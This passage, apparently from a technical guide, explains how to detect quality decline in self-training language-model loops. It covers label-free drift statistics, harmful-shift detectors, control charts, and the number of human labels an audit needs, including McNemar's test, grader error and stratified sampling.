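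Developers can partly correct for this by first running the same loop, with the same learning-rate schedule, on a task with known answers. That shows how much drift occurs, and how far rank and entropy fall, in a run that stays accurate. A much steeper fall in the real loop is a reason to check the answers, and a sharp drop in effective rank is a reason to test whether the final answers still depend on the prompts.

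None of these numbers can replace checking the answers, because the two-worlds argument from the first section also applies to hidden states. The hidden states of a network that consistently gives the wrong answer, 12, can be as stable as those of one that consistently gives the correct answer, 15.

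## Drift detection methods from production monitoring

Companies and hospitals that run machine-learning models also need to notice a decline in performance before they know the right answers. A bank learns whether a loan was a mistake only when the borrower repays or defaults, and for many predictions nobody ever learns the correct answer. Monitoring teams therefore compare current data with data from a period when the model worked well. They call a change between the two *drift*, and many tests for it need no labels.

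### Three kinds of drift

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the correct output and $\hat y=f(x)$ the output of the model $f$. Three things can change:

- **Inputs:** the mix of $x$ changes, for example because a hospital replaces a scanner.
- **Outputs:** the mix of $\hat y$ changes, for example because a spam filter starts to flag twice as many emails.
- **The relation between input and correct output:** the same $x$ now has a different $y$, as when identical houses sell for much more than last year. This is often called *concept drift*.

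Teams can measure input and output drift without labels. Concept drift can leave no trace in unlabelled data.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give an example of how teams interpret output drift. A hospital trains a pneumonia detector in August, and for months about 0.1% of its predictions are positive. In January the figure is 5%. Because the model is the same, the hospital infers that its patient population must have changed.

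In a self-training loop, the anchor set stays fixed while the model changes, so a shift in outputs on that set indicates a change in the model rather than in the inputs. Input drift matters only for the training prompts, especially in loops like R-Zero, where a model writes its own questions.

### Four ways to measure drift

Suppose a developer records the length of 400 answers from the starting model and 400 from the checkpoint after ten rounds. The developer then defines four length bins, each containing a quarter of the starting model's answers.

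| Share of answers | Shortest | Fairly short | Fairly long | Longest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After ten rounds | 15% | 20% | 25% | 40% |

The *population stability index* (PSI), long used in credit scoring, compares the old share $p_i$ of each bin with the new share $q_i$:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The population stability index here is 0.13. It is the sum of the KL divergences from the old distribution to the new and from the new to the old, using natural logarithms. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift, but these limits are conventions and have no fixed relation to accuracy.

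The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* needs no bins. It takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

$$Z=\sup_z|F_p(z)-F_q(z)|.$$

The largest gap at the bin edges is 0.15, because 50% of the old answers but only 35% of the new ones fall in the two shorter bins. With 400 old and 400 new answers, a gap above about 0.096 is significant at the 5% level.

For categories such as predicted classes, the *chi-squared test* compares the observed counts $O$ with the counts $E$ expected if both samples had the same mix:

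$$X^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E}.$$

If we treat the four bins as classes, $X^2$ is 26.1, far above the 5% critical value of 7.8. With the same percentages but only 40 answers per model, $X^2$ would be 2.6, which is not significant, while PSI would still be 0.13. A significance test can therefore flag a trivial change when the sample is large and miss a serious one when it is small.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent texts or images. It compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity across the samples:

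$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)},\qquad k(a,b)=e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/\sigma}.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are different old embeddings, $y$ and $y'$ are different new ones, and $\sigma$ sets the scale. For one-dimensional embeddings with old values 0 and 1, new values 2 and 3, and $\sigma=1$, similarity averages 0.37 within each sample and 0.10 across them, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is about 0.53. To judge significance, one pools the old and new items, splits them at random many times, and checks how often the value is at least as large.

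All of these methods compare totals, which can hide changes on individual prompts. If a model answers A to 100 questions and B to another 100, and then swaps every answer, the chi-squared statistic is zero. On an anchor set, a developer should also count how many prompts have a new most common answer. The significance limits above assume two independent samples, so an anchor set needs a paired comparison, as in the consistency tests.

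### Tests on predicted classes

Lipton and colleagues showed that, under label shift, a classifier's predicted class frequencies change if and only if the true frequencies do, provided its confusion matrix (the table of true against predicted classes) is invertible. Label shift means that class frequencies change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, and solving a set of linear equations gives the new true frequencies.

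Suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients are sick, it flags 18% overall. If the classifier later flags 26%, then the share $s$ of sick patients satisfies $0.9s+0.1(1-s)=0.26$, so $s$ has doubled to 20%.

Now suppose the classifier trained on its own outputs in the meantime. The share of sick patients could still be 10% while the classifier now flags about 19% of healthy people. It would again flag 26% overall, but its accuracy would have dropped from 90% to about 82%. The equations assume a fixed classifier, and self-training breaks that assumption.

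Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured how many examples drift tests need. They altered two image datasets by adding noise, rotating images, removing classes and making other changes. The best method ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the classifier's output probabilities.

| Share of shifts detected | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
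| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Best version of MMD | 43% | 61% | Not tested |

With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones. An anchor set of a few hundred prompts may therefore miss a slight change in any single round.

Output probabilities contain more information than predicted classes, but they are less useful in a loop that rewards certainty, because they change even when the answers don't. Running many tests also produces false alarms. Rabanser and colleagues divided the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten measures and a level of 0.05, any one test would need a p-value below 0.005 to signal drift.

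Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one dataset, the new images showed the same objects as the old ones from different angles, and the classifier remained accurate. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the tests even found a difference between the standard training and test sets, whose sixes lean slightly differently.

To find out whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to tell old data from new. They then checked the original model's accuracy on the examples that this classifier most confidently labeled as new. A developer could similarly train a classifier to tell the starting model's responses from the current checkpoint's, then read the responses it most confidently attributes to the checkpoint. This would probably have exposed the stock phrases in Rentschler and Roberts's runs.

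### Detecting only harmful change

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that drift tests can be too sensitive because they don't measure the model's performance. Several groups have tried to build alarms that go off only when accuracy is at risk.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, train new models to disagree with the deployed one. Their method, Detectron, has four steps:

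1. Train a second classifier to be right on the original training data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new inputs. Weight the terms so that a single extra correct training example counts for more than disagreement on all the new inputs.
2. Remove the inputs on which the two disagree and train another classifier on the rest, up to five in total.
3. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one classifier disagrees.
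4. Repeat the procedure 100 times on unseen data from the original distribution, with different random seeds. Raise an alarm if the new inputs produce more disagreement than 95% of these runs.

If another classifier can easily fit the original data while disagreeing with the model on a new input, the data do not determine the right answer to that input, and the model is extrapolating.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method designed to avoid this repeated training. D3M learns a probability distribution over the outputs of the network's last layer, draws many alternative sets of predictions from it, and records the largest disagreement with the model's normal predictions. Like Detectron, it sets the alarm threshold using the values found on familiar data.

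Both groups tested their methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: a re-collected set of everyday images, tissue images from other hospitals, and heart-disease records from other hospitals. The cells give the share of shifts detected from 10, 20 and 50 unlabelled inputs.

| Method | Everyday images | Tissue images | Heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test on output probabilities | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
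| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy version | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
| D3M | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% | 38%, 25%, 69% |

These are high rates for so few inputs. But D3M's results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points on heart disease even with 50 inputs. The comparison also favours D3M because its false-alarm level was 10%, while the other methods had 5%. On hospital records from successive half-years, where accuracy barely changed, D3M raised few alarms. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that hospitals log its alarms and have staff review them to decide whether to retrain the model or investigate further.

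Detectron assumes that the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays fixed. D3M's guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift. Both methods keep the monitored model fixed.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, instead train a second model to predict, from the input alone, how large the first model's error will be. Using labelled data, they choose a threshold above which the second model flags an input as a likely large error. Let $S(x)$ be 1 for a flagged input and 0 otherwise. In the version that worked best, the alarm rule simplifies to

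$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}S(x_k)\;>\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(x_i^0)+w+\epsilon,$$

where the $x_k$ are the inputs seen so far and the $x_i^0$ are the labelled ones. The margin $w$ allows for sampling error and repeated checking, and $\epsilon$ is the decline that the team will tolerate. If 12% of the labelled inputs have a flag, $w$ is 3 points and $\epsilon$ is zero, the alarm comes when the running share passes 15%.

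The error predictions can be poor as long as they rank inputs roughly correctly. On thousands of artificial shifts, the method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm using the true errors. On US census data from different states and years, only 1.9% of alarms were false, but the method missed about half of the harmful shifts.

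The method controls false alarms only if flagged inputs with small errors don't become more common. A successful self-training loop can violate this condition. If the model learns to solve hard problems and then receives more of them, the second model still flags them as likely errors, and the alarm goes off even though accuracy has improved.

The method cannot detect degradation on a fixed anchor set. The second model uses only the inputs, so it flags the same prompts in every round, even if the trained model has begun to answer 1 to every prompt.

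### A monitor for models that change

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) addresses a setting closer to a self-training loop. It covers how to monitor classifiers that keep updating themselves on unlabelled data, sometimes with pseudo-labels. Such classifiers can collapse to near-zero accuracy without visible warning.

The monitor flags a prediction when the classifier's uncertainty, 1 minus its highest class probability, exceeds a threshold. After every update, it chooses a new threshold on the same labelled calibration set. Let $F$ be the average share of flagged predictions since monitoring began, and $c$ the share of calibration examples that the original classifier got right but the monitor flagged. For error rates, the method rests on the bound

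$$\text{average error rate}\;\ge\;F-c.$$

If $F$ is 30% and $c$ is 5%, at least 25% of the predictions have been wrong on average. This bound holds if the share of all predictions that are correct but flagged exceeds $c$ by no more than the share that are wrong but not flagged. Schirmer and colleagues report that the monitor reliably detected excessive error without false alarms across a range of datasets and update methods.

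Choosing a new threshold each time partly solves the calibration problem, because a general rise in confidence no longer puts every prediction above an old threshold. But if the classifier becomes as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, no threshold separates them. Wrong answers then go unflagged, $F$ falls, and the monitor raises no alert.

A developer with a labelled calibration set can also measure each checkpoint's accuracy on it directly. The monitor adds information only on prompts that differ from those in the set.

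### Comparing drift with a healthy run

A drift test checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. In a self-training loop they normally don't, because each round is supposed to change the model. With enough data, the test will find a significant difference even after a successful round. It is more useful to compare the measured drift with the drift that a healthy run of the same loop produces by the same round.

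Developers can obtain that comparison in three ways:

- **Sample the same checkpoint twice** with different random seeds. The difference shows how much apparent drift comes from sampling alone.
- **Repeat the real loop** with different training seeds. The spread shows how much of the drift depends on chance.
- **Run the loop on a similar task with known answers**, as for hidden-state drift, and keep the runs in which accuracy held up.

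Repeating the real loop can't show that its drift is safe, because the runs may all fail. In He and colleagues' experiment with 512 problems, all three seeds collapsed. A fourth run would have collapsed too, but looked normal beside the others.

Few teams can repeat a large training run 100 times, as Detectron's threshold requires. If healthy runs differ only by chance, a new one has a probability of $1/(m+1)$ of drifting more than all $m$ earlier ones. That is 20% with four earlier runs and 5% with 19. Ranking each run by its largest drift over all rounds keeps these figures valid for the whole run. The ranking is only approximate when the healthy runs come from another task.

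Drift above the healthy range could mean that the model is degrading or learning unusually fast, so someone has to check the changed answers. Drift well below the range is also worth investigating, since the model may have stopped learning.

### Fixed and rolling references

Developers can compare each checkpoint with the starting model (a *fixed reference*) or with the previous few rounds (a *rolling reference*). Rolling references suit businesses whose data change with the seasons, but they can hide a slow decline.

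In the answer-length example, suppose the share of answers in the longest bin rises by 1.5 points per round, from 25% to 40% in ten rounds. With 400 independent answers per round, the standard error of a difference between two rounds is about 3 points, so a 1.5-point rise from one round to the next is indistinguishable from sampling noise. The 15-point rise from the starting model is more than four standard errors.

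A reference that absorbs new data has the same weakness. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain that data collected after a shift gradually enter the reference and make later data look typical. Their method and the one in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) both use a fixed reference to avoid this.

Comparing adjacent rounds is still useful for locating a sudden change. If a fixed-answer collapse begins in round seven, the difference between rounds six and seven will stand out and show the developer which checkpoint to examine. The fixed reference should be the starting model. If the developer replaces it after each round that seems acceptable, it becomes a rolling reference.

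### Control charts

Factories use *control charts* to notice when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. One of the most sensitive to small changes is the *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954. Let $z_t$ be the latest measurement's distance from its expected value, in standard deviations. The chart starts at $S_0=0$ and follows

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-k),$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the sum shrink when measurements are near their expected value, and the zero prevents good rounds from building up credit that could hide later bad ones.

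If every measurement is exactly one standard deviation too high, a CUSUM with the common settings $k=0.5$ and $h=4$ rises by 0.5 per round and passes 4 in round nine. A rule that requires a single measurement above three standard deviations would never raise an alarm.

With normally distributed noise around the same shift, CUSUM takes about eight rounds on average to detect the shift, and the single-measurement rule takes about 44. CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 340 rounds, compared with once in 740 for the single-measurement rule. A 15-round loop would be half over before CUSUM raised an alarm, so it makes sense to measure several checkpoints within each round. CUSUM is best for slow decline, since a sudden collapse will usually exceed a single-measurement limit at once.

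In a self-training loop, the chart's expected value should come from healthy runs at the same point in training. If healthy runs average a PSI of 0.10 against the starting model by round five, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then a value of 0.13 gives $z_5=1.5$. If the expected value were instead zero, the starting model's PSI against itself, the chart would raise an alarm in every successful run.

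The false-alarm figures also assume independent measurements, but checkpoints from one run are correlated. A run that happens to drift more than average in round four will probably do so again in round five. Developers should therefore replay the healthy runs through the chart and raise $h$ until false alarms are rare enough.

Even a well-tuned CUSUM will give a false alarm if it runs long enough. Liu and colleagues instead limit the probability of ever giving one. Their method starts with a stake of 1 and places bets that gain when new scores differ from the reference and are at best fair while nothing changes. If it raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% however long monitoring lasts, plus a small allowance for error in the reference data.

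In a self-training loop, this guarantee is useful mainly for external prompts, whose distribution should stay the same. The model's own outputs change as soon as training begins, so a betting test on them would signal drift even in a healthy run.

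## How many fresh human labels an audit needs

Drift tests and the other label-free signals can show that a model has changed, but people have to check some of its answers to find out whether it got worse. Kim (2026) notes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that expert ratings are costly and hard to scale, so it helps to work out beforehand how many an audit needs. That number depends mainly on how small a drop in quality the developer wants to detect and whether both checkpoints answer the same prompts.

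### Drawing and grading the sample

An audit sample has to be random because it represents all the answers that nobody checks. If staff pick answers that look odd, they will overestimate the error rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions as random draws from a much larger population, an assumption behind the usual margins of error. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), tests that combined human labels with a model's grades became less reliable when the labelled items were not a random subset.

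Each audit should also use a new sample. Suppose a developer tests ten equally accurate checkpoints on the same 370 prompts and keeps the one with the best score. If each pair of checkpoints differs in correctness on 15% of the prompts, the best score will be about 2 points too high on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on a fresh sample removes this bias.

The developer must keep the audit sample and its labels out of the loop. Labels can help stabilise training, as in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, but labels used that way can no longer measure the loop fairly. After an audit, the developer can train on its labels, as long as later audits use different prompts.

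Graders should not know which checkpoint wrote an answer, because someone who expects round ten to beat round one may grade round ten's borderline answers more leniently. Mixing the answers of both checkpoints in random order prevents this, and also means that a grader who gets stricter during the day does so for both checkpoints.

### The error rate of a single checkpoint

If people find $x$ errors in $n$ answers, the estimated error rate is $\hat e=x/n$. The textbook 95% interval is $\hat e\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat e(1-\hat e)/n}$, which works poorly for small samples. If the audit finds no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the error rate is certain to be zero.

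Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this interval on simulated tests with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, and Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 items also favour Wilson. With $z=1.96$, it is

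$$\frac{\hat e+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 5 errors in 100 answers, the textbook interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%, and the Wilson interval from 2.2% to 11.2%.

When an audit finds no errors, a simple rule gives the highest error rate that is still plausible. If the true rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ answers is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

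$$n\ln(1-e)=\ln 0.05\approx-3,\qquad\text{so}\quad e\approx\frac3n.$$

After 300 answers without an error, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 1%. This is slightly lower than the upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval because the bound is one-sided.

The rule is useful for auditing unanimous answers, where the loop's own metrics don't reveal mistakes. To show that fewer than 0.5% of these answers are wrong, people would have to check 600 and find no errors. A single error would raise the bound to about 0.8%.

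### McNemar's test for two checkpoints

To learn whether a model got worse, a developer compares its accuracy with that of an earlier checkpoint. If the earlier checkpoint still exists, both can answer the same new prompts. Here is an invented result for 400 prompts:

| | New checkpoint right | New checkpoint wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old checkpoint right | 280 | 40 |
| Old checkpoint wrong | 20 | 60 |

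Accuracy fell from 80% to 75%. The two checkpoints differ in correctness on 60 of the 400 prompts, so the *flip rate* is 15%. The other 340 contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy.

*McNemar's test*, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the flips. If the two checkpoints are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use a one-sided version that looks only for degradation. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, its p-value is the chance of at least $b$ heads in $b+c$ fair tosses:

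$$\text{p-value}=\sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}.$$

For 40 losses and 20 gains, the p-value is 0.007, which is strong evidence of a real decline. If the same accuracies had come from two separate samples of 400 prompts, it would be about 0.045.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that this exact version is somewhat too cautious. They prefer the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.005 here. Arawjo also recommends it for samples of fewer than 100 items. His software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels.

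### Sample sizes for a given drop

A developer planning an audit has to choose an acceptable chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, often 5%, and of missing a real decline of a given size, often 20%, which means a *power* of 80%.

Score each prompt 1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 for no flip. The average score is the drop in accuracy, $d$. If the true drop is zero, the variance of a single score equals the flip rate $p$, so the average over $N$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p/N}$. The alarm goes off when the measured drop exceeds $z_\alpha$ standard errors. To exceed that limit with the desired power, the true drop must be $z_\alpha+z_\beta$ standard errors. Solving for $N$ gives

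$$N=\frac{p\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{d^2}.$$

This is the power formula of Kübler and colleagues, solved for sample size. For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, $z_\alpha=1.645$ and $z_\beta=0.842$, and the square of their sum is 6.18. To detect a fall from 80% to 75% at a flip rate of 15%, an audit needs $6.18\times0.15/0.05^2$, or about 370 shared prompts.

With separate samples, the variances of the two accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ replace the flip rate:

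$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\big[a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)\big]}{d^2}.$$

This gives about 860 prompts for each checkpoint. The table shows other drops from a starting accuracy of 80%.

| Drop in accuracy | Separate samples, per checkpoint | Shared prompts, 15% flip rate | Shared prompts, 30% flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 20,100 | 9,270 | 18,500 |
| 2 points | 5,130 | 2,320 | 4,640 |
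| 5 points | 860 | 370 | 740 |
| 10 points | 230 | 93 | 185 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times the sample, so a human audit can realistically find a loss of 5 points but rarely one of 1 point. An audit of 370 shared prompts would detect a 2-point drop only about a quarter of the time, so a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the model is unharmed. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) made the same point about small test sets in language research.

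Sharing prompts helps less as the flip rate rises. For a drop from 80% to 75%, the benefit disappears at a flip rate of 35%, which is the rate to expect if the two checkpoints' mistakes were unrelated. Comparing with the starting model will usually give a higher flip rate than comparing with the previous round, because the model has had longer to change. But the accumulated drop may also be larger, and because the formula squares the drop, it affects the number of labels needed more than the flip rate does.

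The developer can't know the flip rate before anyone grades the answers, but can find an upper limit without labels if the tasks have a definite final answer. A prompt can flip only if the two checkpoints give different answers. If the answers differ on 22% of prompts, the flip rate is at most 22%, and using that figure gives a safe sample size. Some flips come from random sampling of the answers and would occur even if the model hadn't changed.

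A two-sided test, which looks for improvement as well as decline, needs about 27% more items than a one-sided test. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) planned for a two-sided test and calculated that it needed 796 observations per condition to tell 50% from 57%. Miller's worked example, also two-sided, needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference.

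All these figures assume that the prompts are unrelated. In one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the true standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave, because questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. An audit with that problem would need nine times as many questions for the same precision. The same problem can arise when a model writes its own questions and many of them are variants of a few templates. The audit should then draw few questions from each template.

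### Labels per prompt

The number of labels each prompt needs depends on the task. In a task with a definite final answer, one reference answer per prompt is enough to grade both checkpoints, so the audit for a 5-point drop needs 370 reference answers with shared prompts and 1,720 with separate samples. For essays or advice, people have to judge each checkpoint's response, so 370 shared prompts need 740 judgements, which is still less than half of the 1,720 needed with separate samples.

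A reference answer can also grade any number of further samples without more labelling. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points when each model answers ten times instead of once. Each prompt then has a fractional score, such as 7 out of 10, so McNemar's test no longer applies. Kübler and colleagues instead randomly flip the sign of each prompt's score difference, repeat this thousands of times if needed, and count how often the resulting average is at least as large as the real one. Treating the ten answers as ten separate prompts would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

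*Stratified sampling*, which *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) simulates by grouping answers by confidence, can reduce the number of labels further.

### A drop of 0.3 points

Kübler and colleagues applied their tests to *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. One quantization lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 57.15% to 56.87% on 20,282 benchmark questions with known answers. The quantized model lost 453 questions that the original had answered correctly and gained 395 that the original had missed.

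They computed three p-values: 0.025 from pooling all questions, 0.046 from looking for the worst drop on any single benchmark, and 0.076 from combining the separate benchmark results. They count a drop as significant if any of the three is below 0.05, and conclude that their method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3 points.

That seems too strong. Using three tests this way can raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations. With a strict correction for three tests, the significance threshold would be 0.017, and this drop would not meet it. By the formula above, an audit would need about 31,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop this large at the same 4.2% flip rate. Few teams could pay people to write that many answers every round.

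### Leaving out prompts that rarely flip

Because only flips provide evidence, Kübler and colleagues advise removing items that are unlikely to flip. They tried this on MMLU-Pro by running the original Llama-3.1-8B ten times with some randomness. The model got 5,604 of the 12,032 questions right every time or wrong every time, so leaving these out would save almost half the work.

But in the two quantized versions checked, 14% and 11% of all flips were on questions that the method would have removed.

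The advice is riskier for a self-training loop. Quantization changes a finished model slightly, so answers to borderline questions tend to flip first. Self-training can make the model fail questions it always used to answer correctly. Suppose the starting model reliably solves 500 of 1,000 prompts, and the loop makes it fail 30 of these without changing anything else. Accuracy falls by 3 points, but an audit that left out the 500 would find no decline. Leaving out the prompts that the starting model always got wrong would also hide any progress on them.

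For tasks with a definite final answer, the developer can save labels more safely by running both checkpoints on the full random sample and asking people for reference answers only where the two final answers differ. Those are the only prompts where one checkpoint can be right and the other wrong. If the answers differ on 20% of 370 prompts, the comparison takes 74 reference answers and gives exactly the same result as labelling all 370. It doesn't measure either checkpoint's accuracy, because nobody has checked the answers that match.

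### Mistakes by the graders

Suppose graders make a mistake on a share $g$ of responses, equally often on right and wrong ones and independently each time. A true drop $d$ and flip rate $p$ will then appear as

$$d'=(1-2g)\,d,\qquad p'=p+2g(1-g)(1-2p).$$

The drop looks smaller than it is and the flip rate looks larger, and both effects increase the sample size the audit needs. The table shows this for a 5-point drop and a true flip rate of 15%.

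| Grader error rate | Apparent drop | Apparent flip rate | Shared prompts needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5 points | 15% | 370 |
| 5% | 4.5 points | 22% | 660 |
| 10% | 4 points | 28% | 1,070 |
| 20% | 3 points | 37% | 2,570 |

Error rates in this range occur in practice. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), five people did each of two listening tasks with known answers. Their accuracy ranged from 62% to 100% on one task and from 88% to 92% on the other.

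Mistakes in reference answers do less damage, because the same mistake affects both checkpoints. If 10% of the references are wrong and match neither checkpoint's answer, those prompts can't flip, and the audit needs about 410 prompts instead of 370. Wrong references do more damage when the person who wrote them made the same mistake as one of the checkpoints, because a loss then counts as a gain.

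Two people can grade the same responses separately to estimate $g$. The formula for two models with independent errors applies to them too, so 18% disagreement implies an error rate of 10%, not counting any mistakes they share.

A majority vote of three such graders would lower the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and the audit would then need about 520 prompts instead of 1,070. It would need more judgements, however, about 2,280 instead of 2,130, even if the third person graded only the responses on which the first two disagreed. When prompts are plentiful, it is therefore better to have one person grade each response and a second person grade only enough of them to measure disagreement.

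Some disagreement among graders comes from the question rather than careless grading. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses language-understanding items that each have 100 human labels, with the items sampled across different levels of human disagreement. On an item where people split evenly, a single grader's verdict is close to a coin toss. Developers should decide how to score such items before they know which checkpoint the choice would favor.

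The most serious errors in a self-training loop are fluent wrong answers that people accept. The share of wrong answers that graders miss may grow from round to round, especially if the loop rewards persuasive writing, as it did in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment. Suppose 20% of the answers are wrong at the start and graders miss 10% of those, so the audit measures an error rate of 18%. Later, 25% are wrong and graders miss 28% of those. The audit still measures 18%, and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise.

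Graders are less likely to be swayed by persuasive text if they write down their own answer before they see the model's. Where this is impractical, a developer can measure how often graders are fooled. The developer has the current checkpoint answer problems that have an answer key, then mixes its wrong answers in with the answers graders normally review, without showing them the key.

If graders miss a share $m$ of wrong answers and reject a share $f$ of right ones, an observed error rate $e'$ corresponds to a true rate of

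$$e=\frac{e'-f}{1-m-f}.$$

With $m=15\%$, $f=5\%$ and an observed error rate of 21%, the true rate is 20%, because the two kinds of grading mistake nearly cancel. Grading mistakes also change the rule for zero errors. If graders miss a quarter of wrong answers but never reject a right one, 300 answers with no reported errors give an upper bound of 1.3% on the error rate instead of 1%. Both corrections need a new estimate of $m$ in every round, and that estimate is uncertain. If graders accept 10 of 100 planted wrong answers, the 95% interval for $m$ runs from about 6% to 17%.

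## Getting more from each label: stratified samples, judges and repeated tests

Detecting a 5-point drop takes about 370 reference answers, and a loop of 20 rounds may need an audit after every round. Developers can manage with fewer reference answers if they choose more carefully which answers people check, or if they add grades from a language model. They also have to account for repeated testing, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm.

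### Stratified samples

In a *stratified sample*, the developer sorts the answers into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* sorts them by the model's stated confidence. If stratum $j$ holds a share $\pi_j$ of all answers, and people find that a fraction $\hat\theta_j$ of its checked answers are right, the estimated accuracy is

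$$\hat\theta=\sum_j\pi_j\,\hat\theta_j.$$

In the invented example from the section on calibration, 68% of answers had high confidence before training and 32% had low confidence. If people find 85% of the first group right and 33% of the second, the estimated overall accuracy is $0.68\times0.85+0.32\times0.33$, or about 68%.

The estimate stays valid when confidence is miscalibrated, because the developer uses confidence only to sort answers into strata, not as a probability. The developer knows the exact size of each stratum, and a random sample within it gives an unbiased estimate of its accuracy. If answers with 99% confidence are right half the time, people checking a random sample of them will find about half wrong.

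How much stratifying helps is another matter. For a large pool, the sampling variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\sum_j\pi_j^2\,\frac{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}{n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of labels in the stratum. This is small when the strata differ a lot in accuracy. Before training, stratifying the invented example in proportion to the size of each group saves about 27% of the labels compared with a simple random sample. After five rounds, 95% of the answers have high confidence and the saving is about 1%. The estimate is still valid, but the loop has used up most of the information in the confidence scores.

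The study simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. It grouped the answers into confidence bands, revealed whether the answers in a random sample were correct, and repeated the sampling 5,000 times. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when every band got the same number of labels and 2.46 points when each got a number proportional to its size. A simple random sample, with no bands, would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did much worse than that because most answers were in one or two bands, but most of the labels went to the other bands.

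The ideal allocation also gives more labels to bands with accuracy near 50%, where a single label is least predictable. It lowered the error only to 2.41 points, and it requires knowing each band's accuracy in advance. A developer can approximate it by first checking a pilot sample of ten answers per band. Because the pilot results then affect how many more labels each band gets, averaging all the labels in a band together can bias the estimate. The study avoids this bias by counting the pilot answers as known and estimating the rest of the band from the later labels alone.

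### Errors that low-confidence audits miss

Checking only the answers the model is unsure about can hide a rise in total errors. In the invented example, a low-confidence audit would cover 215 of the 320 errors before training but only 30 of the 360 errors after five rounds. The audit would show 86% fewer errors even though the total rose. After five rounds, checking all 50 low-confidence answers would establish only that overall accuracy was between 2% and 97%, because the other 950 answers would remain unchecked.

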